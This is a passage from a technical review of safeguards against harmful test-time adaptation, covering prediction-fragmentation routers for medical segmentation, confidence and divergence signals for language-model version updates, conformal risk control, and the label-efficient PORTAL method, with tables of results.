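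Jiang and colleagues also plot the scores of the three groups separately. Beneficial cases cluster at low scores, while harmful and negligible cases both peak at high scores. This suggests that skipping high-scoring images avoids most of the harm. If harmful cases had the same score distribution as negligible ones, skipping 85% of all images would have prevented at least 85% of the harmful flips. Given the small gain in accuracy, CAS would then also have lost about 45% of the beneficial flips.

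The plots also conflict with the paper's case study, which describes images whose predictions go from correct to wrong as overly sensitive to augmentation. The model's outputs for different views of these images should differ, so the images would get low scores and the system would keep adapting to them. Measuring the share of harmful flips prevented at each skip ratio would show which account is right.

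Results on Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, support the case study. With TPT, CAS had an AUC of 95.61%, but its AEP was 87.30%, lower than the 87.60% for random skipping. This could happen if TPT turns more correct predictions wrong than it corrects. If CAS skipped only images whose predictions TPT wouldn't have changed, accuracy would stay at TPT's level at every skip ratio, which would put TPT at 87.3%. The AEP for random skipping would then imply that CLIP alone scored about 88.2%. CAS would have correctly identified the images whose predictions TPT changes and kept adapting to them, even though the changes did net harm.

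The same thing happened on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. With STS, CAS had an AUC of 98.94%, but its AEP was 93.63%, below the 93.87% for random skipping. CAS is therefore useful for avoiding wasted computation when adaptation helps on average, but a developer needs labelled data to find out whether it does.

### Prediction fragmentation in segmentation

In segmentation, a system can examine where two masks differ as well as whether they do. To compute a signal they call prediction fragmentation, Wang and colleagues compare the source mask with the adapted mask and record how many separate regions changed and what share of the whole image changed. If an update changes 400 voxels, the changed share is the same whether the voxels form one block or 20 separate blocks, but the number of regions is 1 in the first case and 20 in the second.

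Reading the two masks takes about 37 milliseconds per step and requires no gradients. The signal is available only after at least one adaptation step, because the second mask doesn't exist until then.

Wang and colleagues tested whether fragmentation predicts harmful accepted area (HA), the share of the edit that lies in regions that became less accurate. They calculated rank correlations across all cases and steps:

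| Signal | Prostate MRI | Cardiac MRI | Driving, mild updates | Driving, aggressive updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed regions | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Changed share of the image | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.27 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Entropy | 0.12 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Disagreement between augmented copies | – | 0.26 | – | – |

In the first three settings, the number of changed regions correlated with HA at 0.50 to 0.60. On the medical scans, this was well above the correlations for the other kinds of signal. Entropy barely predicted HA on the cardiac scans, which fits the earlier finding that a model can make a wrong edit confidently.

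But much of the cardiac correlation may follow from how the two measures are defined. Wang and colleagues count only regions of at least 16 voxels, the same minimum they use for HA, so a scan without a region that large gets zero on both measures. In their repeated cardiac run, 98 of the 230 cases had no such region after four steps. Of the other 132 cases, 86 had an HA above zero. Even if the number of regions were unrelated to HA among those 132 cases, these counts would produce a rank correlation between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how many cases tie. The reported correlation after four steps was 0.60.

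So the cardiac figure is weak evidence that more fragmented edits are more harmful. It may show only that edits must be large enough to be scored before they can count as harmful. This problem affects the prostate result less, because about 80% of its case-step pairs had a scored region. But on Prostate158, another prostate benchmark, the correlation with HA was only 0.05 for the number of regions and 0.16 for the changed share.

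### Why the signal reversed under aggressive updates

For driving, the aggressive updates used a learning rate 20 times that of the mild ones and ran for eight steps instead of four. Under these updates, the number of changed regions correlated negatively with HA (95% interval −0.24 to −0.05). The extra steps didn't cause this, because the correlation was already −0.10 after the first step and stayed negative when Wang and colleagues looked at only four steps.

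They attribute the reversal to the size of each update. When the source model is weak and the updates are large, the model relabels whole areas of the image, and the number of regions is of little use to an evaluator. As the relabelling spreads, for example, neighbouring regions can merge, so the count falls while the damage grows. The system can count regions without labels, but it needs labels to find out that a high count no longer indicates harm.

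Fragmentation also describes a whole case, so it can't identify which edits within that case are harmful. On the difficult prostate scans, 79% of the harmful regions each covered less than 5% of the edit, compared with 90% of the beneficial ones. Harmful regions also lay closer to the largest changed area, as if the update had let the main edit grow too far. A filter that discarded small, isolated edits would therefore have removed a larger proportion of the beneficial regions than of the harmful ones.

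### Which cases will lose Dice

Correlations across steps don't show whether an early reading can identify the cases that will end up worse. Wang and colleagues therefore took each signal after the first step and tested how well it ranked cases by their outcome at the end of adaptation. They used two definitions of harm, an HA in the highest third and a fall in the Dice score:

| Signal after one step | High HA, prostate | High HA, cardiac | Dice fell, prostate | Dice fell, cardiac |
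|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed regions | 69% | 72% | 46% | 43% |
| Changed share of the image | 69% | 69% | 45% | 43% |
| Size of the gradient | 68% | 62% | 44% | 37% |
| Entropy | 68% | – | 56% | – |

These are AUCs, so 50% is no better than guessing. Fragmentation was moderately good at finding cases with a high HA, though on the prostate scans it did no better than entropy or the gradient. On Prostate158, its AUC for high HA was 48% to 51%.

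No signal usefully predicted which cases would lose Dice, with AUCs ranging from 37% to 56%. The lowest AUC, for gradient size on cardiac scans, had a 95% interval of 30% to 45%, so it was reliably worse than guessing. Larger gradients tended to go with improvements in Dice. Reversing the signal would give an AUC of 63%, but a developer would need labelled cases to know to reverse it.

Therefore, none of these signals could reliably predict which cases would be among the 58.7% of cardiac cases that lost Dice. A system that uses fragmentation to avoid harm avoids the harm that HA measures, which can affect different cases.

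### Signals for language-model version updates

Sheng and Lu compared signals more broadly on a related problem, predicting which questions a language model answers correctly but its developer's newer version will get wrong. They studied five pairs of successive models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

Their baseline signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. They then added one other signal at a time and measured the change in AUC on held-out questions. One such signal was the token-level divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for each next word differ along the new model's answer. Among questions that the old model had answered correctly, the results were:

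| Benchmark | AUC of the new model's confidence | Change from adding token-level divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 62% to 78% | −7.1 to +3.8 points |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 57% to 68% | −0.7 to +8.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42% to 80% | −7.9 to +23.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 62% to 79% | −2.0 to +11.2 |

The best signal depended on the task and the pair of models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's confidence alone had an AUC of 82% to 85%, and adding measures of the old model's uncertainty rarely improved on it. Divergence helped most often on harder mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works when correctness depends on a single choice, while a program that a model writes fluently and confidently can still fail because of one line. Combining several comparisons between the old and new models rarely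 did better than using the best one alone.

Confidence appears to predict harmful flips well on MMLU-Pro partly because the test included only questions that the old model had answered correctly. On those questions, every error by the new model is a harmful flip, and low confidence is a reasonable sign of error. A deployed system has no labels to identify those questions. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUC fell to between 59% and 63%. Low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, which aren't flips.

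Testing only on questions that the old model answered correctly can make a measure of change look like a measure of harm. Sheng and Lu also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the old and updated models' probabilities for the answer options differ. Its AUC for predicting harm was 94% to 100% on those questions, but 67% to 77% on all questions. The higher AUC is close to guaranteed by definition, because any change from a correct answer is harmful.

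Knowing exactly which answers an update changed is not enough to identify the ones it harmed. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, 365 of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro answers went from right to wrong, but accuracy rose by 2.1 points, so about 428 must have gone from wrong to right. A system that returned the old answer whenever the two models disagreed would lose more correct answers than it saved.

Sheng and Lu tested whether the signals could help in practice by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The only clear net gain was on HumanEval, for the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. Using divergence to pick the questions caught five of 17 harmful flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164, but they chose that signal after seeing the results. On GSM8K, for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, using the new model's confidence caught 40% of the harmful flips, while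 using divergence caught 27% and slightly lowered accuracy.

A version update is only an analogy for test-time adaptation. The developer trains the new version in advance and it stays fixed during use, so someone can label a sample of questions, learn which signals predict flips between the two versions, and apply the result to later questions. TPT makes a different update for every image, and TENT keeps changing the model as test inputs arrive, so a pattern learned from earlier updates may not hold for the next one. New versions also come from further training on other data, whereas TENT and TPT reinforce the model's own predictions on the test inputs. The problem with filtering by correct answers also applies to test-time adaptation, because it follows from the definition of a harmful flip.

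### Estimating accuracy and monitoring a stream

Other researchers estimate the adapted model's overall accuracy. *AETTA* (2024) does this without labels by comparing the model's predictions with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Frequent disagreement suggests low accuracy, and the system can reset the model when the estimate falls too far.

If a model has collapsed into giving every image the same label, its predictions may agree perfectly, so high agreement can be misleading. Wang and colleagues tried a similar signal on the cardiac scans and found a correlation of only 0.05 with HA, indistinguishable from zero. This wasn't a fair test of *AETTA*, because their network was trained without dropout, which they had to add afterwards.

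Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not show which inputs an update harmed. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, an update made 40 correct predictions wrong and corrected 50 others. A perfect estimator would show accuracy rising from 80% to 81%, which gives no sign of harm, and it couldn't distinguish the 40 newly wrong predictions from the 150 that had been wrong all along.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) addresses the different decision of when to raise an alarm about a model that adapts along a stream of inputs. Risk here means the model's average loss, such as its error rate. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, so such a monitor needs a statistical test that stays valid when applied continually.

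An alarm can signal that the model has become unreliable and that it may be time to stop adapting, but it doesn't identify which predictions to distrust. Suppose an update has turned 120 correct predictions wrong and corrected 20 among the latest 1,000 images, raising the error rate from 20% to 30%. The alarm would be justified, but 700 of the predictions would still be right, 20 of them only because of adaptation. Some of the 120 harmed predictions would also have reached users before there was enough evidence to trigger the alarm.

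A monitor that detects rising risk can also miss the harm from episodic adaptation. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model that resets after every case doesn't accumulate drift. It can harm the same share of cases throughout a stream, with no upward trend in risk.

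## Undoing or rejecting harmful updates

A warning signal prevents harm only if the system acts on it. A gate is a rule that accepts or rejects each proposed update. It will sometimes accept harmful updates and reject helpful ones, so its value depends on how often it makes each mistake and how much harm each one does.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, show that a gate improves performance on average exactly when

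π · α · G > (1 − π) · β · L

Here π is the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, G is the average gain from a beneficial update, and L is the average loss from a harmful one. The gate accepts a share α of the beneficial updates and a share β of the harmful ones.

Suppose a system proposes a separate update for each of 100 scans. Seventy of the updates would raise the scan's Dice score by one point, and the other 30 would lower it by six. The gate accepts 80% of the beneficial updates (56) and 40% of the harmful ones (12). Although 82% of the accepted updates help, they add only 56 points while the harmful ones remove 72, for a net loss of 16. Accepting every update would have lost 110 points, so the gate reduced the harm, but making no updates would have been better. To break even while still accepting 80% of the beneficial updates, the gate could accept at most 31% of the harmful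 ones.

A gate can also pass this test and still be worse than having no gate. It beats accepting everything only if the losses it avoids exceed the gains it gives up:

(1 − π) · (1 − β) · L > π · (1 − α) · G

If each harmful update in the example cost only half a point, the gate would gain 50 points, but accepting everything would gain 55.

Adding a second check lowers β only if the two checks make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 20% of harmful updates and their errors are independent, both accept only 4%. If they fail on the same updates, β stays at 20%. Requiring an update to pass both checks can also lower α.

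A test that decides whether to keep an update must count gains and losses on every input the update will affect. Cheng and colleagues studied a language model that repairs programs and stores written instructions for later use, without changing its weights. A gate tested each instruction to decide whether to store it. When the model used an accepted instruction on every kind of task, its average score was 0.713, compared with 0.775 when it stored nothing. When it used the same instruction only on the kind of task where the gate had tested it, the score was 0.816, so the harm came from tasks the gate hadn't covered.

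### How the fragmentation router works

Wang and colleagues built a gate for segmentation from their prediction-fragmentation signal. They call it a router because it sends each scan to one of three treatments. For the cardiac scans in M&Ms, it works as follows:

1. The source model segments the scan.
2. The system takes one trial adaptation step and segments the scan again.
3. It calculates a fragmentation score from the two masks. For cardiac scans, this is the share of the scan that changed.
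4. It compares the score with two cut-points, which divide 20 calibration cases into equal thirds. The cut-points are 0.017% and 0.026% of the scan.
5. If the score is above the upper cut-point, the system rolls back and outputs the source mask. If it is between the two, the system takes a second step and then moves the weights halfway back to the source model's. If it is below the lower cut-point, the system takes three steps in all.

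For the prostate scans, which came from several hospitals, the score is the number of changed regions. The system then either keeps the result of the first step or rolls it back.

A case that the router rolls back still uses one step, the trial. On the cardiac scans, the router averaged 1.67 steps per case, compared with four when every case got the full budget.

### What the router gained and gave up

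The upper cut-point would have rolled back a third of the calibration cases, but it rolled back 130 of the 230 cardiac test cases:

| Cardiac scans | Four steps for every case | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that got worse | 58.7% | 20.0% |
| Average loss in those cases | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Cases that improved | 41.3% | 23.5% |
| Average gain in those cases | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Cases rolled back | 0% | 56.5% |
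| Mean HA | 0.177 | 0.013 |
| Mean Dice | 0.849 | 0.849 |

The best fixed budget, three steps, had a mean harmful accepted area (HA) of 0.129, and the router cut this by 90%. The router also removed about two thirds of the worsened cases, but it removed over two fifths of the improved cases too, and the remaining improvements were much smaller.

Mean Dice matched the source model's, with a difference of 0.00002 and a confidence interval that included zero. Never adapting would have given about the same Dice and an HA of zero. Wang and colleagues reply that a developer can't know in advance whether adaptation will help on new inputs. They point to driving scenes in fog, rain and snow, where the router raised mIoU by 0.007 to 0.010 over the source model. Adapting every image for eight steps raised it by 0.012 to 0.023, but with a much higher HA.

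HA is low on the cardiac scans mainly because there were few edits. Of the 100 cases that the router adapted, only 17 had a changed region large enough to score, and mean HA among those 17 was 0.180.

The score also didn't correctly rank cases by how much they would benefit. In the 54 cases with the lowest fragmentation, which got the most adaptation, Dice fell by an average of 0.0004, and none of the edited area lay in beneficial regions. In the 46 cases with intermediate scores, Dice rose by 0.0005. These changes are tiny, but they suggest that a low score indicates a small edit rather than a useful one.

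The 90% reduction in HA, from 0.129 to 0.013, may be optimistic because Wang and colleagues tried 12 versions of the router on the same 230 test cases before settling on its design. They later reset the cut-points using the 20 separate calibration cases, but kept the design. To check the result, they replaced the score with the number of changed regions, which the search had never tried, and kept the group sizes the same. HA with this replacement was 0.037, higher than with the original score but still far below 0.129.

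### Two prostate benchmarks

Prostate158 is a cleaner test because Wang and colleagues had not used it to design the router. They kept the cardiac design and reset only the cut-points, using 32 cases from the new benchmark. The router rolled back 39 of the 126 test cases and cut mean HA by 39%, from 0.228, the best result for a fixed budget, to 0.139. Mean Dice was 0.8000, compared with 0.8023 for the best fixed budget and 0.7985 for the source model.

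On the prostate scans from several hospitals, the router cut HA by 42%, from 0.171 to 0.099, but it lost accuracy compared with taking one step for every case, the budget that did best on the calibration cases. Mean Dice was 0.739 with the router and 0.752 with one step, a loss of 0.013 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.025). The source model scored 0.738, almost the same as the router.

The loss arose because the router rolled back the cases that adaptation could have improved most. The source model's mean Dice was 0.578 on the 42 cases the router rolled back and 0.869 on the 51 it adapted. The fragmentation score identified difficult scans, which are risky to adapt but can also benefit most from adaptation. After routing, 21.5% of all cases had improved and 29.0% had got worse.

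### Comparing the router with random rollback

Because a rolled-back case has an HA of zero, rolling back a share r of the cases at random lowers mean HA on average to

(1 − r) × mean HA without rollback

To find out how much the fragmentation score adds, Wang and colleagues kept the number of cases in each treatment group the same and assigned the cases at random 1,000 times:

| Benchmark | Cases rolled back | HA with best fixed budget | HA with router | HA with random assignment |
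|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac | 57% | 0.129 | 0.013 | 0.060 |
| Prostate, several hospitals | 45% | 0.171 | 0.099 | 0.133 |
| Prostate158 | 31% | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.164 |

The Prostate158 comparison leaves out the step that moves the weights halfway back to their source values, which lowered the router's HA by a further 0.022. Without that step, random assignment did practically as well as the router, and about 40% of the random draws matched or beat it. The drop in HA from 0.228 therefore came from adapting fewer cases and adapting them less, with no detectable contribution from choosing the right cases.

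On the cardiac scans, the choice of cases did matter. None of the 1,000 random assignments had an HA as low as the router's, and selecting cases by entropy gave an HA of 0.054. But random assignment still achieved about three fifths of the router's reduction from 0.129. Its mean Dice was also slightly higher, at 0.8494 compared with the router's 0.8489, so using the fragmentation score instead of random assignment lowered HA but did not improve accuracy.

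On the prostate scans from several hospitals, the router did better than random assignment, but its HA of 0.099 was indistinguishable from the 0.104 that came from selecting cases by entropy. In a related test on driving scenes, choosing cases by fragmentation gave an HA of 0.213, compared with 0.220 for choosing them at random. The fragmentation score clearly helped only in fog.

Wang and colleagues also applied the router to two other adaptation methods on the cardiac and prostate scans, one of them at two learning rates. HA fell in all six combinations, but random assignment reproduced 69% to 86% of each reduction. A lower HA after rollback therefore doesn't by itself show that a signal can detect harm. Showing that requires comparison with a random control that has the same rollback rate.

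### Why HA is hard to certify

A developer might want a guarantee that harm will stay below a chosen limit. Conformal risk control can provide one for some measures of harm. The developer runs the gate on n labelled calibration cases at different thresholds and finds the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(n · R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where R is the mean risk on the calibration cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If new cases come from the same population, their expected risk will then stay within the limit.

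The method requires the risk to be monotone in the threshold, so a stricter gate must never increase the risk in any case. HA doesn't satisfy this when a gate can reject individual regions. Suppose an update changes 400 voxels, in a harmful region of 100 and two beneficial regions of 200 and 100. As the gate becomes stricter, it might reject the regions in this order:

| Regions rejected so far | Accepted voxels | HA | Harmful voxels as a share of the original 400 |
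|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 25% | 25% |
| Larger beneficial region | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| Both beneficial regions | 100 | 100% | 25% |
| All three regions | 0 | 0% | 0% |

HA rises from 25% to 100% even though the gate accepts no additional harm, because rejecting beneficial edits shrinks the denominator. Wang and colleagues therefore certify the measure in the last column instead. Its denominator is always the area of the full edit before any rejections, so it cannot rise as the gate becomes stricter.

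A stricter threshold can raise a case's HA because the gate can reject parts of an edit. If the gate could only keep the whole adapted mask or return the source mask, each case's HA would either stay the same or become zero. A stricter threshold could then never raise HA, and the standard method would apply to HA itself. The three-way router isn't an all-or-nothing gate either, because moving its cut-points can also change how many steps a case gets.

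Even when the guarantee holds for the substitute risk, HA can be well above the limit. On 34 difficult prostate scans, Wang and colleagues set a limit of 0.20. The substitute risk was 0.139, but the HA of the accepted edits was 0.367. Across seven combinations of benchmark and limit, HA was 1.7 to 4.0 times the substitute risk. The guarantee also covers only the average over cases, so it doesn't protect any particular patient.

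A small calibration set restricts which limits can be certified. Even a gate that rejected every edit would have a bound of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. For the eight prostate cases this bound is 0.111, so no threshold could certify a limit of 0.10. Wang and colleagues note that Learn-Then-Test can handle risks that are not monotone and might certify HA directly, but they didn't try it.

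### PORTAL: using a few labels to choose

PORTAL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, obtains correct labels for a few images during use and chooses among several sets of predictions. For a batch of images, the candidates might be the source model's predictions, those made with recomputed normalization statistics, and those averaged over each image and its mirror image. The system makes all these predictions before it sees any labels from the batch, so the labels can't influence them.

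PORTAL then groups the images by what the candidates predict. Images on which all the candidates agree don't help choose between them. For any other image, one label shows which candidates were right, so it informs every comparison at once. PORTAL keeps these results across batches and uses the candidate with the highest estimated accuracy for the current batch.

Suppose two candidates disagree on 25% of the images in a batch. PORTAL's evidence about such images is equivalent to ten labels, of which six favour the source model, two favour the adapted model and two favour neither. The source model's estimated lead over the whole batch is

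0.25 × (6 − 2)/10 = 0.10

or ten percentage points. If the next k labels all favoured the adapted model, the adapted model's lead would be

0.25 × (k − 4)/(10 + k)

It would therefore need at least five more labels to overtake. If PORTAL can get only three more, it stops, because no result from those three could change the choice.

PORTAL also stops when another label would cost more than it could be worth. With two candidates, the expected gain from any further labels is at most

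(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

where d is the leader's estimated lead and s is the standard deviation of the uncertainty about it. In the example, d is 0.10 and s is about 0.06, so the gain can't exceed 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues usually set the price of a label at 0.2 points, so price alone wouldn't stop the search here.

The first stopping rule saved most of the labels. In one test on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, PORTAL reached 59.35% accuracy with 140 labels. Continuing until the system was confident in its choice took 393 labels and reached 59.39%.

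### Net batch harm and new errors

Zhang and colleagues report two measures of harm alongside accuracy. New errors are harmful flips, so their share of all images is the negative flip rate. Net batch harm lets corrections offset new errors within a batch, but not between batches:

net batch harm = (1/N) · Σ_b max(0, new errors in batch b − corrections in batch b)

where N is the total number of images. Suppose there are two batches of 100 images. In the first, ten predictions go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. In the second, five go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. New errors are 15/200, or 7.5%. Net batch harm is 6/200, or 3%, since the second batch improved overall. Accuracy rises by two points.

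Net batch harm cannot exceed the rate of new errors, and it depends on how the evaluator groups the images. In one set of PACS predictions, new errors were 11.2% of images. From these same predictions, Zhang and colleagues calculated a net harm of 2.0% for batches of 64, 0.4% for groups of eight batches, and zero when they treated each kind of picture as one group. Net batch harm is therefore comparable between studies only if the groups are the same size.

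### When images arrive one class at a time

The strongest evidence for PORTAL comes from changing the order of the PACS images. The source model, trained only on photographs, classified 50.88% of the non-photographic images correctly. Recomputing normalization statistics and using mirrored copies gave 59.68% accuracy when the images arrived one style at a time. The same method's accuracy fell to 22.58% when they arrived one class at a time, consistent with the earlier example of a batch with nine dogs and one cat. By choosing for each batch, PORTAL reached 51.28%.

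Always adapting had a net batch harm of 32.41%, compared with 0.34% for PORTAL. New errors must be at least as common as net batch harm, so always adapting turned at least 64% of the source model's correct predictions wrong.

PORTAL scored only 0.40 points above the source model, so its main benefit on this stream was avoiding damage. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know the order of the pictures in advance. When the pictures were sorted by style, it scored about 59.3%, slightly below always adapting but well above the source model.

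### Preventing harm and losing gains

A simpler gate on PACS shows how much benefit a stricter rule gives up. It labels three images per batch, starting with those on which the source and adapted models disagree. It accepts the adapted predictions only if they are right on enough more of the three images than the source model's:

| Lead required on three labelled images | Accuracy gain | New errors | Net batch harm |
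|---|---|---|---|
| None (always adapt) | 8.80 points | 11.18% | 2.00% |
| One | 7.03 | 5.16% | 0.69% |
| Two | 4.26 | 2.31% | 0.24% |
| Three | 1.53 | 0.62% | 0.03% |

Requiring a lead of one removed 54% of the new errors. It also removed 39% of the corrections, calculated as the accuracy gain plus the new errors, which fell from 20.0% to 12.2% of images. Each stricter rule prevented more harm but gave up more accuracy. A developer would choose a strict rule only if a new error is worse than an old error left uncorrected.

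The gate accepts or rejects a whole batch, so it can't protect a class whose accuracy falls in batches that improve overall. Always adapting raised accuracy on sketches of elephants by 44 points and lowered it on sketches of giraffes by 34. Requiring a lead of one reduced the gain to 20 points and the loss to 12.

In other tests, the adaptation itself did more harm than good. Always using one adapted model on PACS lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. A gate that accepted the adapted model only when it made fewer errors on three labelled images per batch raised accuracy by 2.26 points, or by 1.79 when Zhang and colleagues left the labelled images out of the score. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four datasets, always adapting lowered accuracy by 11.26 points. The gate reduced that loss to 0.35 points, avoiding 97% of the damage but still doing slightly worse than not adapting.

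### Why most accepted batches can improve and the gate still cost accuracy

On ImageNet-C, the starting point was EATTA, which already adapts using a few labels per batch. The gate decided whether to replace EATTA's predictions with those of a version that also used mirrored images. It accepted the replacement for 20.3% of 11,730 batches. Accuracy rose in 77.3% of the accepted batches, fell in 9.0% and stayed the same in 13.7%.

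With the gate, error fell by 0.59 points, from 50.14% to 49.55%. Always using the replacement would have lowered it by 1.41 points, to 48.73%. The gate rejected four fifths of the batches and lost more than half of the available improvement, so it satisfied the first inequality for a useful gate but not the second.

Some of the 0.59 points also came from images whose labels the system had used to make its choice. Excluding the labelled images that EATTA later learned from, the gain was 0.29 points. The average of four labels per batch is also an undercount, because it omits additional labels used in trial updates. When Zhang and colleagues gave the gate three labels of its own per batch, in addition to EATTA's three, the gain was 1.01 points, or 73% of the gain from always using the replacement.

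A test on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, shows how large this effect can be. With three labels for every eight images, choosing among CLIP's predictions appeared to raise accuracy by 1.37 points, but the gain on the images without labels was 0.06 points. When the system applied each choice to the next batch, accuracy fell by 0.09 points. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in their main comparisons by keeping the images the system may label permanently separate from those they use to score it.

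Using only a few labels to choose a method can also lead to the wrong choice. For images with altered brightness or JPEG compression, choosing between two methods using 75 random labels picked the worse one 24% to 39% of the time. When one method is good almost everywhere, choosing between methods may not be worthwhile. On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing statistics with mirrored images reached 79.65% accuracy without labels, while PORTAL reached 79.26% with about 612 labels.

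Old labels can also mislead. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues kept every candidate's predictions the same but abruptly changed which predictions were correct. PORTAL relied on its earlier evidence, requested no new labels and kept its old choice, so accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Gradually discounting older labels raised accuracy to 67.7%. A deployed system therefore needs some new labels even when its past evidence seems decisive.

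### What each approach requires

The methods differ most in when they need correct labels:

| Approach | Labels before use | Labels during use | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation router | A calibration set, to choose and check the treatments | None | One trial step per case and a comparison of two masks |
| Certified region gate | A calibration set, to set the threshold | None | An adapted mask and the model's probabilities for every voxel |
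| PORTAL | None for the choice itself | A few per batch at first, then occasional checks | Predictions from every candidate |

The system calculates the router's cut-points from differences between masks, so setting them doesn't require labels. But a developer needs labels to decide what to do with each group and to check whether the adapted cases improve on balance. On the prostate scans, such a check could have indicated in advance that the router would lose accuracy.

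The rollback threshold also has to be calibrated for the kind of image. When Wang and colleagues applied a medical rollback threshold to photographs of the retina without adjusting it, the system rolled back 97.8% of cases. The changed areas covered about 40 times as large a share of the image as they did in cardiac scans. Mean Dice returned to the source model's 0.635, although adapting every image would have given 0.646.

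Most of PORTAL's computation goes into producing the candidates. In one test with CLIP, predicting from eight views took 16.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.2 for one view, while choosing among the candidates took about half a millisecond per batch. Of the other safeguards, CAS skipping and TTRL-Guard use no labels during operation, Settlement needs text known to be human-written, and periodic resets need a stored copy of the source weights.

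The hardest requirement to meet is often getting labels while the model is in use. PORTAL needs labels for part of each batch before it outputs predictions for the rest. A hospital would need a specialist to label some scans while other patients waited for their results, whereas the router could process each scan as it arrived.
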